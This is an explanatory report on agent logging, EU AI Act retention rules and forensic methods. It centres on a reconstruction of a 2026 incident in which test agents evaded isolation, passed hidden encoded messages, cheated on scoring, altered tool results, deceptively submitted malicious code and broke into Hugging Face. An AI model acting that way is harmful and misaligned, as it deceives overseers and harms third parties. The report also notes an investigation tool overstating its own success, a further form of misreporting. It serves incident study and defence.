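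### Keeping prompts without collecting secrets

Full prompts are useful evidence, but they also accumulate secrets. If the bug-fix agent reads `config.yaml`, the database password enters its context, and a log of full requests stores another copy with every later model call. The ticket may also name a customer. Anyone who breaks into the log archive could then obtain more than the original attacker did.

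Companies have three main ways to limit this. Redaction at collection removes the sensitive text before any system stores it. Encryption keeps the text but restricts who can read it. A keyed hash uses a secret key to replace each value with a code, and the same value always gets the same code.

| Method | What an investigator can still do | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction at collection | See that something sensitive was there | The value, permanently; whether two redactions hide the same value; an exact replay |
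| Encryption with restricted access | Read everything after getting the key | Quick searches of the full text; everything, if the company loses the key |
| Keyed hash | Find every record with the same value; check a value they already know | The value itself; similar values; matches between systems with different keys |

Redaction gives the strongest privacy when it works, but its mistakes are permanent. A rule that matches common credential formats may miss a password in an ordinary sentence. A broader rule that removes every long random string would catch more passwords but also delete trace identifiers and content hashes, which investigators need to match records.

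Encryption keeps the most evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a separate key for each event from a batch key, so an auditor who needs three events can read only those three. But if a court orders the company to hand over the batch key, the recipient can read the whole batch. Deleting one event's key doesn't permanently erase the event, because the batch key can produce that key again. Destroying the batch key could make up to 99 other events unreadable. The researchers leave open whether destroying keys would satisfy the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

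The event records hold only a hash of the content, so a company can delete the content without breaking the chain. A tombstone replaces part of the chain itself, which breaks a link that the system then has to work around.

Ordinary hashes give little privacy for values that are easy to guess. If the developer's identifier is a four-digit number, a laptop can hash all 10,000 possibilities in well under a second. Sharif's draft relies on ordinary hashes for inputs and outputs, although it tells companies to treat hashed personal data as personal data when someone asks for erasure. A keyed hash prevents anyone without the key from guessing values this way. In the bug-fix case, it would let an investigator find every other run that handled the same password without seeing the password. If the company changes the key, hashes made before and after the change won't match, so it needs to keep the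 old key to search for the same value in older records.

It makes the most sense for the company both to replace recognised passwords with keyed hashes at collection, since an investigator rarely needs the password, and to encrypt the full prompts in the archive. It can also replace names and account numbers in the searchable index with keyed hashes. Replacing passwords makes the stored prompt slightly different from what the agent's software wrote, so the record's history should list each replacement. The company should still change the leaked password at once, which also makes any copy the filter missed harmless.

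### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties cover "high-risk" systems. These are either systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit decisions, or safety parts of regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be covered, while one that only fixes software bugs probably would not.

Three articles matter most for logs.

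- Article 12 covers design. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events have to help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use.
- Article 19 covers providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
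- Article 26 covers deployers, which use a system in their work. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same six-month minimum for logs under their control.

Other EU or national laws, particularly data protection law, can change the retention period. Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with the documentation that financial law requires.

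None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The change took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
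|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without a design change |

The August revision of Sharif's draft still gives the old date, even though it appeared after the change. It also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. A company that uses the draft as a compliance checklist should compare it with the law.

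### What the law leaves open

Article 12 specifies no file format, field names or level of detail. It sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who checked the result, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. For other systems, the article leaves open whether a log needs full prompts, tool arguments or the name of the person who approved an action. It doesn't require hash chains or any other protection against tampering.

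The retention duties apply only to logs under a company's control. If the provider holds the model's records and the deployer holds the storage log, each can keep its own part while nobody keeps the identifiers that connect them. The European Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, which may resolve part of this gap.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough for Article 12 when people and AI work together. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and poor oversight, which such logs don't show. That is a reasonable argument for recording who approved the upload and what they saw, but Article 12's wording doesn't clearly require it.

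The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is more specific about agents. It defines auditability as whether authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. It recommends that developers build the logging and a way for users to see what an agent did for them, and that deployers protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent. The report also warns that logs can become targets because they contain sensitive inputs.

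More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the guidance, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes, so it is a good sign of what experts expect, but it is not law. Bengio and colleagues also write that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This overstates the EU's requirements, since Article 12 requires automatic logging but doesn't mention tampering.

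Experts also disagree about whether to record the model's reasoning. The Singapore report recommends that developers log it, while Agent Flight Recorder leaves it out because the form varies between models, the content may be confidential, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Where the contract allows, it seems better to keep the reasoning in encrypted form, as a source of leads.

### How long is long enough?

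Keeping records for six months may not be long enough to investigate a hidden intrusion. Suppose the company deleted the bug-fix records on 14 April 2027, six months after the upload. If it discovered the leak after 188 days, the 2014 average mentioned earlier, the records would have been gone for six days. Sharif recommends keeping records for 12 months for high-risk systems, to allow time for audits and investigations. At the archive prices assumed earlier, the extra six months would cost about $73 a month for a million events a day, so privacy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than storage costs.

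The company should set the retention periods for all the connected sources together. A year of agent logs is much less useful if the identity provider deletes its sign-in records after 30 days. The company also has to keep decryption keys, old parsers and the keys used in keyed hashes for as long as it keeps the records that depend on them.

When an investigation begins, the company should suspend automatic deletion for the affected runs in every system, including those of outside suppliers. The European Union's July amendment also lets its AI Office order the companies it supervises to keep data needed to check whether they comply with the Act, but such an order can't recover records they have already deleted.

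## How did investigators rebuild the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion from agent records?

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit software flaws. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged messages through Artifactory, the store from which they downloaded software packages, and worked together on ways to cheat. Between 10 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers (programs that process datasets) in Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents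 were behind it, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

Four groups have published reconstructions, each from different records. Hugging Face published the first, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and added a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as theirs. A month later, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* presented evidence left by the agents on the public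 web.

| Investigators | Main records | What these records show best |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own platform logs; agent logs from an outside sandbox | Which commands reached its systems |
| Wijk and colleagues | The agents' message board; about 1,300 transcripts | What the agents read, wrote and reasoned |
| OpenAI | Its own research systems; files from an outside account that agents used | Which of its agents and models took part |
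| Swarm traces | More than 80,000 scripts and other payloads from public web links | What code the agents wrote |

### Two sets of logs at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort its security alerts, noticed the intrusion when several weak signals fitted together. It then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity.

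Hugging Face had first tried commercial models run by outside providers. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, so the credentials in the log never left the company. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem at OpenAI, where filters interfered with their use of GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI gave them unfiltered access. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

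According to Hugging Face, the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The disclosure gives no timings or comparison with manual work, and when it was published, the company was still checking whether the attack had affected customer data. The claim is plausible for a first pass through the log, but it doesn't cover the whole investigation.

According to passages quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the later timeline combines two sets of logs. The first came from an outside code sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while stopping the attack. The second came from the company's own platform, mainly its API and the machines that process datasets. The investigators worked out which shell command or test submission each sandbox entry represented, then matched the entries with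 the platform logs. The agents had split and encrypted many of their payloads (the scripts and data they sent), and GLM-5.2 decoded most of them.

The agents controlled the sandbox, so its logs are much weaker evidence that a command reached Hugging Face than a matching entry in the platform logs. Investigators still need the sandbox logs for attempts that failed before reaching Hugging Face, and most of the agents' actions achieved nothing.

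Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, or just under three actions per cluster. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the daily totals from 9 to 13 July as 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. About 44 per cent of the recovered actions fell on 11 July, the day the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's systems.

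These totals include only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number is probably higher. They also include the agents' work in the outside sandbox, starting at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The 17,600 actions were therefore not all attacks on those systems.

### A million fragments, 5,855 files

Most of what Wijk and colleagues learned about how the agents worked together comes from the message board. Agents posted by creating directories in Artifactory and using the directory's name as the message. OpenAI copied this part of Artifactory on 20 July. The copy held about 20 million files and directories, and the researchers kept only the 1.2 million or so whose names started with "zz", the agents' usual way of marking a message.

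To check the filter, they and an OpenAI researcher examined the other 18.8 million entries and found no sign of deliberate messages. But in a random sample of those entries, more than 90 per cent came from agents trying to cheat on their tasks. The filter was therefore suitable for studying what the agents told each other, but would be a poor choice for studying everything they did.

A directory name has room for only a short text, so agents sent a file by cutting it into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The researchers and their AI analysts put the files back together in five steps:

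1. Search the names for signs of a piece of something larger, such as "12of40", or a running number followed by a long string of random-looking characters.
2. Group the pieces whose names start with the same text.
3. Sort each group by number, remove the labels and join what remains.
4. Decode the result, usually from base64, a way of writing any data in ordinary characters.
5. Test whether the decoded data is a valid file of a known type, such as a compressed archive or a Python script.

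The patterns in step 1 were deliberately broad, so they also matched ordinary messages. Step 5 removed most of the false matches, because ordinary text rarely decodes into a valid archive.

| Result | Groups | Entries | Share of all 1,200,597 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid file | 4,489 | 619,366 | 51.6% |
| Clearly a file, but incomplete or damaged | 1,366 | 428,803 | 35.7% |
| Possibly a file, without clear evidence | 918 | 33,271 | 2.8% |
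| Single entry that resembled a piece | 13,088 | 13,088 | 1.1% |

The researchers counted only the valid and damaged files, a total of 5,855 files in 1,048,169 entries. When a piece's name included the expected number of pieces, the number found nearly always matched. Damaged files averaged 314 pieces, compared with 138 for valid ones. This difference is consistent with pieces going missing at random, since a longer file has more chances to lose one. Most of the files were compressed, so one missing piece could make much of a file unreadable.

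Pieces of files make up 87 per cent of the entries, so a chart of raw entries would make it look as if the agents did little except exchange files. When the pieces are reassembled and each file is counted once, files make up only about 8 per cent of the items the researchers could classify. In their charts, the researchers corrected for this by weighting each piece by one divided by the number of pieces in its file. Less is known about the files' contents, because the researchers ran or read far fewer than the 4,489 files they decoded.

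Wijk and colleagues give two different counts of the messages that were not files. Their text gives about 63,000, and one table gives 63,363 for 7 to 13 July, counting only information, questions and results. Another table lists a further 3,810 coordination messages, such as requests to stop, and 3,115 automatic log entries for the same week, which brings the total to 70,288. The larger count is better because requests to stop are messages too, but it is still slightly too low. Another 75,169 entries from that week remain unclassified, and although most are probably stray pieces of files, a few thousand may be messages.

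### Which agent wrote which message?

Agents posted under names they had chosen, and nothing prevented one agent from using another's name. One did so by accident on 13 July. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published cryptographic keys that let others check their signatures. The researchers' AI analysts found valid signatures on only 429 of the 70,288 messages (0.6 per cent).

For the rest, investigators had to find the transcript of the agent that wrote the message. A transcript records one agent's actions and reasoning, so it should contain the tool call that created the directory. Matching messages to transcripts showed that names usually did refer to one consistent agent. The researchers had mistaken "PHASEONE", a word in many of the messages, for a stage in a joint project, and learned from the fuller set of transcripts that it was an agent's name.

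To find out who had read each message, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the five most important posts and the ten most important reads in each section of a transcript, then paired the posts and reads that referred to the same message. This produced about 110,000 messages, far more than the 70,288 on the board. Some were duplicates, but the researchers think more were posts that had failed, for instance because the text was too long. Transcripts include attempted posts that never reached the board, so an investigator who has only the transcripts could credit agents with messages that nobody received.

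### How a sample exposed the missing transcripts

OpenAI first gave the researchers about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents had used. To check how much these roughly 285 transcripts covered, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for their writers among them. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack, the researchers could trace only three.

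OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25 per cent of them. Allowing for missed matches, the set held roughly 30 per cent of the activity. The search for signs of intrusion had therefore missed most of the discussion of it, probably because such a search finds agents that carried out known steps, but not those that gave advice, asked questions or tried something the investigators didn't yet know about.

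OpenAI then ran a much simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's location followed by "zz". This returned 1,196 transcripts, bringing the researchers' total to about 1,300. They repeated the test on another random sample of 100 messages. An AI analyst traced 93 to the exact tool call and six more to a particular agent. Most of those six dated from after the end of the agent's transcript or from a period lost when its container reset. Two came from an agent that had noted in its reasoning that it could not remember sending them. The analyst found no writer for the remaining message.

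From these results, the researchers estimate that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity and record a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself. With a sample of 100, the share traceable to an exact call could plausibly be from about 86 to 97 per cent. A separate estimate put the activity lost to container resets at 3 to 4 per cent, which is consistent with these figures.

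The test measures coverage of one message board, which OpenAI estimates held at least 95 per cent of the messages that agents exchanged through Artifactory. Some agents also shared files through outside services. Agents altered tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent. They appear to have done so only in small tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler changes.

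Wijk and colleagues had been willing to publish using the smaller set of transcripts, with a warning that it might be incomplete. The sampling test estimated how much was missing, and after seeing the estimate, OpenAI invited them back to examine a fuller set.

### Rebuilding the time of each action

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover them soon enough. The researchers instead used clock readings that happened to appear in the transcripts, such as the output of the `date` command or the current time in a website's reply. A script collected these readings and rejected any that didn't fit the order of the transcript or its start and end times.

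For actions between two readings, they assumed that every entry in the transcript took equally long. If readings at times a and b are n entries apart, the estimated time of entry k is

t_k = a + (k/n)(b − a).

Suppose an agent's records show a clock time of 12:00:00 and, 20 entries later, one of 12:10:00. Spacing the entries evenly gives an estimate of 12:02:30 for the fifth. But if the third was a command that ran for eight minutes, and the other 19 shared the remaining two minutes equally, the fifth would have finished at about 12:08:25, almost six minutes later than estimated.

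Before the first reading and after the last, the script extended a straight line fitted to the nearby readings if there were at least four of them and the fit was good. Otherwise, it filled in times back to the transcript's approximate start or forward to its approximate end.

To test the method, the researchers hid one known reading at a time and estimated it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 90 per cent of estimates were within about a minute. The error was under five minutes in 99.8 per cent of cases, but nearly 300 cases had larger errors. The fifth-largest error was about 20 minutes, and the largest was about nine hours.

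The researchers acknowledge that the test over-represents the parts of a transcript where clock readings are dense. If an agent checks the clock 1,000 times in its first hour and never in the next ten, nearly all the test cases come from the first hour, when every hidden reading has another a few seconds away. The next ten hours contribute no cases, even though the estimates are least reliable there. Hiding several hours of readings at once would be a harder test.

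OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions. Ten of these were clock readings, which were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between readings, and their estimated times were correct to within a few minutes, but ten cases are too few to show how often such estimates are off by hours.

These estimated times are accurate enough to chart activity per hour, but not to show which of two agents acted first when the estimates are a minute apart. The message board can sometimes show the order, because an agent can't read a message before another agent has posted it.

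An outside record also supports part of the timeline. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public repositories in which agents stored tools, command output and stolen files. A threat-monitoring service found 544 objects in them, retrieved 510 and recorded the upload times on its own platform, independently of the transcripts. The uploads began at 17:01:52 UTC on 11 July, about an hour after Wijk and colleagues' estimate of when an agent first ran code at Hugging Face. They ended at 01:38:36 on 12 July, close to the time when a large share of the agents stopped in the transcripts, around 01:30. The agents may also have moved to other repositories at about that time, so this match could be partly chance.

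### What the AI analysts got wrong

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of five million tokens is roughly 3.75 million words, which would take a person about 250 hours to read, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the full set for 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but had no time to read much of the output from several searches.

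They report a range of errors and weak results:

- One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a person returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
- The first search for deception missed the altered tool results.
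- A text pattern found 351 apparent alerts from traps that agents had set to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The researchers expect most of these to be false positives.
- A classifier could not reliably tell two kinds of cheating project apart, so the researchers merged them in their charts.

The most worrying errors for an investigator are those that consistently favour one side. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too severe, because other agents had approved the change. The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. Reading more transcripts would not correct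 this bias, because the same model would judge them all the same way.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and made up about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found no deception in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have detected any. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using GLM-5.2, which had no part in the attack. Giving a sample of the same transcripts to an unrelated model would have been a useful check on METR's analysis.

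The analysis used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of that paid for analysing the message board. OpenAI also raised the researchers' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Few companies could afford this after an ordinary incident. The researchers think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they could not have covered so much material in six days without AI.

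### How two investigations became one

On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems that had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. The investigation led to an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, where agents had stored files. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response. The attacks could therefore have been connected, but someone else could also have obtained the credentials. Hugging Face then reported that its records also contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. Two unrelated attacks are very unlikely to share the credentials, the server name and the account.

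The companies could make this match without a common log format, but they needed the exact values because keyed hashes made with different keys would not have matched. On 27 June, an alert had led OpenAI's responders to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

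The published accounts agree on the main sequence of events but differ on some details. According to OpenAI's report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and shared them on the message board. Wijk and colleagues describe what appears to be the same discovery but report two working credentials. The accounts may be counting different things, such as all the credentials the agent found and only the ones it had tested, but neither explains the difference.

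They also differ on why the agents attacked. Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), infers that the agents expected to find the test's datasets and solutions on its systems. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score their answers. AI analysts labelled the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The analysts judged the scoring program the main motive for around 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent, but the researchers did not check the labels closely.

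Hugging Face's logs probably could not have shown whether an agent was looking for solutions or for clues about scoring, because an agent with either aim might open the same dataset. The transcripts include the agents' reasoning, which makes it possible to tell the two apart. Stated reasoning is weak proof of a motive, but similar statements from dozens of agents, written before they acted, are better evidence than one agent's explanation afterwards.

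The accounts agree, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI used the METR findings in its own report, and Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's other claims, such as its count of 41 affected workers. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

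### Scripts recovered from public links

Swarm traces is based on public information. On 11 September, three of its investigators learned that OpenAI's agents had tried in June to use a product made by their start-up, Parse. While looking for traces of this, they found a dozen links from a public link-shortening service. Each led to a fragment of code and the identifier of the next link. Together, the fragments formed a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network.

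The investigators then scanned millions of the service's links from the period and wrote programs to follow the chains. In two weeks, they recovered more than 80,000 payloads. The agents had used hundreds of encodings, some with several layers of compression and encryption, and the keys to some payloads were in other chains.

Chains are harder to repair than the numbered pieces on the message board. An investigator who is missing piece 12 of 40 still has the other 39 and knows where the gap is, but when the twelfth link of a chain is missing, nothing in the first 11 leads to the thirteenth. Collecting links in bulk may still recover the later part of the chain, though without a record of how it connects to the earlier part.

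Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, but it confirmed that the payloads matched material from its own investigation. That is good evidence that the code came from the attack. It doesn't prove that every script ran, and the study describes them as scripts that the agents tried to run. An agent might publish a draft, a corrected version and a copy for another agent, and only one of the three might start. The 80,000 payloads therefore can't be compared with Hugging Face's 17,613 actions.

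Proof that a script ran has to come from evidence other than the script, such as a process record on the target machine or output that only the script could have produced. The study found that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's report, which states that agents accessed Hugging Face's messaging platform, supports part of this finding. The script alone would show that an agent had prepared a search, but not whether the search returned anything.

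The public dataset leaves out credentials, user names and details of Hugging Face's internal systems. The investigators also withheld the payloads they couldn't decode and the names of the link services. Outsiders can read the decoded scripts, but these sensible precautions make it hard for them to repeat the reassembly from the original links. They also can't repeat the METR analysis, because OpenAI has not published the transcripts.

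## How can one test whether normalised records are good enough for an investigation?

The METR researchers discovered how much their first transcripts left out only when they checked them against a random sample of messages. A company can run similar checks before it has an incident. It needs measures of whether an investigator could prove what happened, and a test incident whose course it already knows.

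### What to measure

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Relevant actions recorded ÷ relevant actions that happened |
| Precision of matches | Correct links ÷ links made |
| Recall of matches | Correct links ÷ true links |
| Questions answered | Answers that are right and that the records prove ÷ questions asked |
| Traceability | Findings that lead back to original records proving them ÷ all findings |
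| Evidence lost | 1 − (relevant events left after reduction ÷ relevant events before it) |
| Time to an answer | Median time from question to answer |

Completeness is the hardest to measure, because nobody has a full list of what happened in a real incident. It is easier to measure in a planted incident, because the people who planned it know every step.

Precision and recall have to be reported together. If a run has 60 true links between its records and the matching software makes 50 links, 45 of them correct, the software's precision is 45/50 (90 per cent) and its recall is 45/60 (75 per cent). Software that leaves doubtful records unmatched, as ExecWeave does, will have higher precision and lower recall, which is usually the better trade-off for an investigation.

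Time measurements should count an unanswered question as taking the full time limit, because otherwise a team that gives up on the hard questions will look fast.

The measured loss of evidence depends heavily on which events count as relevant. LogApprox, for example, kept every event specific to the six attacks that Michael and colleagues ran, but for one attack it kept only 36 per cent of the events that carried information somewhere new. A company should therefore list its relevant events before it reduces the log, so that nobody can choose a definition that suits the result.

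### Why smaller logs and fuller records prove little

The reduction ratios that vendors often advertise count all events equally, so they don't show whether the decisive events were kept. If 20 events in a log of a million are decisive, a method that deletes 90 per cent of the log has the same ratio whether it keeps all 20 or none. The heaviest reductions that Michael and colleagues tested sometimes kept almost none of the decisive events.

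Counting the fields a parser fills is also misleading. In *Beyond Collection*, Holeman, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) ran 50 known attacks on Linux software and converted the network, web and process records into OCSF, Splunk's Common Information Model (CIM) and the Elastic Common Schema (ECS), using only the fields each format requires. They counted how many of the 743 signs of attack in the raw data survived, and checked whether the converted records clearly showed all three stages of each attack: the break-in, the attacker's code running, and the connection back to the attacker.

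| Format | Signs of attack kept | Attacks with all three stages visible |
|---|---|---|
| CIM | 63% | 10 of 50 |
| OCSF | 58% | 10 of 50 |
| ECS | 57% | 10 of 50 |

CIM did best on the first count because it requires more fields, but many of the extra fields held weak clues such as packet sizes. None of the three formats requires a field for the body of a web request, where most of the web attacks carried their malicious code, so 27 of the 40 web attacks left no clear sign of the break-in. Companies can add the body as an optional field, so a well-configured system could do better than these results, which describe what the formats guarantee.

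For agents, the equivalent gap is missing tool arguments. Suppose a normalised record of the upload has 12 fields and only the command is blank. The record is 92 per cent complete, but an investigator can't tell from it whether the agent ran the test script or leaked the password.

### How the form of a log changes a model's answers

Language models now do much of the reading in large investigations, so a company should also test how well its model reads the converted records. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026) introduces AuditBench, a benchmark of 51 scenarios, 15 of them harmless. The researchers recorded 25 scenarios on their own Windows and Linux machines and took the other 26 from a public DARPA dataset. They gave five models operating-system logs and four tasks, and scored the answers with F1, which combines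 precision and recall. The table below gives the best scores when the models read the logs as a provenance graph, with one line for each action and the two items it connected.

| Task | Best score, researchers' own logs | Best score, DARPA logs |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a real attack from a false alarm | 1.00 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.45 (GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) |
| Find how the attacker kept access | 0.80 (GPT-5 mini) | 0.60 (GPT-5) |
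| Find moves to other machines | 0.62 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Find stolen data leaving | 0.77 (GPT-5) | 1.00 (GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) |

The fifth model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five date from 2025 and newer models have overtaken them, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The perfect score for stolen data in the DARPA logs is based on only two attacks.

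Most of the errors were false alarms, and precision is a more useful measure of them than the false-positive rate. When Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the DARPA logs for moves to other machines, it found 6 of 19 and raised 33 false alarms. An analyst who checked all 39 reports would find that 85 per cent of them were wrong. The false-positive rate was only 0.05 per cent because it divides the false alarms by all 61,121 lines in the logs.

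Anand and colleagues also tested whether the form of the log mattered by giving the models some of the logs in raw form. The graph form is much shorter. One five-minute recording shrank from 1.2 million lines to about 5,200. The table compares F1 scores on the scenarios that the models could read in both forms. It leaves out attacks that moved to other machines because only one was available in both forms.

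| Model | False alarm or attack: raw / graph | Kept access: raw / graph | Stolen data: raw / graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.73 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.00 / 0 | 0.57 / 0.80 | 0.62 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 0.47 | 0.57 / 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.62 / 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.57 | 0.29 / 0.33 |

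On all three tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with raw logs and Llama 4 Maverick did better with the graph. GPT-5 mini recognised all three attacks in the first column from the raw logs and none from the graph. These scores cover only 12 attacks, so a single miss can change a score a lot. The false alarms are stronger evidence that the form matters. Together, the models raised 75 false alarms on scenarios that existed in both forms, and only one appeared with both. A company therefore can't assume that a format that suits one model will suit another, and should repeat the test when it changes the model or the format.

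The way software splits a long log can also affect the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash found all five data thefts when it read the graph in 400-line pieces, but only two with 200-line pieces and three with 800-line pieces. Testing each format with several sizes can help show whether a difference comes from the format or from where the cuts fell. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests 11 models on another incident analysis benchmark and concludes that their reasoning and reliability still need to improve.

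### SherAgent and the tool that overrated itself

Companies sometimes rely on an investigation tool's own count of its successes, which can be too high. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the security team of a large internet company that already used a language model to investigate alerts. The model had broad instructions and wrote its own database queries. When the researchers audited its reports by hand in January 2026, only 64.7 per cent of its investigations had succeeded, well below the rate the tool reported. The difference came mainly from reports that sounded plausible but contained invented facts.

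The replacement, SherAgent, works backwards from an alert to the attacker's way in:

1. The model decides what to look for, such as the process that created a file, and fills in a prepared database query.
2. It reads the results, including full command lines and file paths, and keeps at most three events.
3. The software adds these events to a tree that shows which branches the model has explored.
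4. The model checks the tree for a recognised way in, such as a file that a browser downloaded. If there isn't one, it follows another branch.
5. If a query finds nothing useful, the model widens it, for instance from a file's name to its folder.
6. If every branch runs out, SherAgent reports that the investigation failed.

The company's logs were already in OCSF format, but 11.4 per cent of cases still lacked records that the investigation needed. One cause was software that had filtered out or merged too many file events. In one case, someone had renamed a text file as a Python script and run it, but the log had no record of Python opening the script. SherAgent found the script's name in a command line and traced it back to a downloaded archive. It labels such a link a "potential correlation". A parser that shortens command lines to save space would remove the text needed for this kind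 of repair.

The researchers compared the two tools on 175 cases that an investigator could solve and 25 that nobody could, running each tool three times.

| Result | SherAgent | Older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Found the correct way in (175 solvable cases) | 92.2% | 61.1% |
| Claimed success in an unsolvable case (of 25) | 2 or 3 | 17 to 22 |
| Gave the same result in all three runs | 88.5% | 66.5% |
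| Average time | 185 seconds | 393 seconds |
| Average model cost | $0.10 | $0.16 |

The test was deliberately hard. The researchers chose 125 of the solvable cases because records were missing, and the 25 unsolvable cases because the older tool had wrongly claimed success on them. The older tool would probably do better on ordinary alerts, judging by its 64.7 per cent in the January audit.

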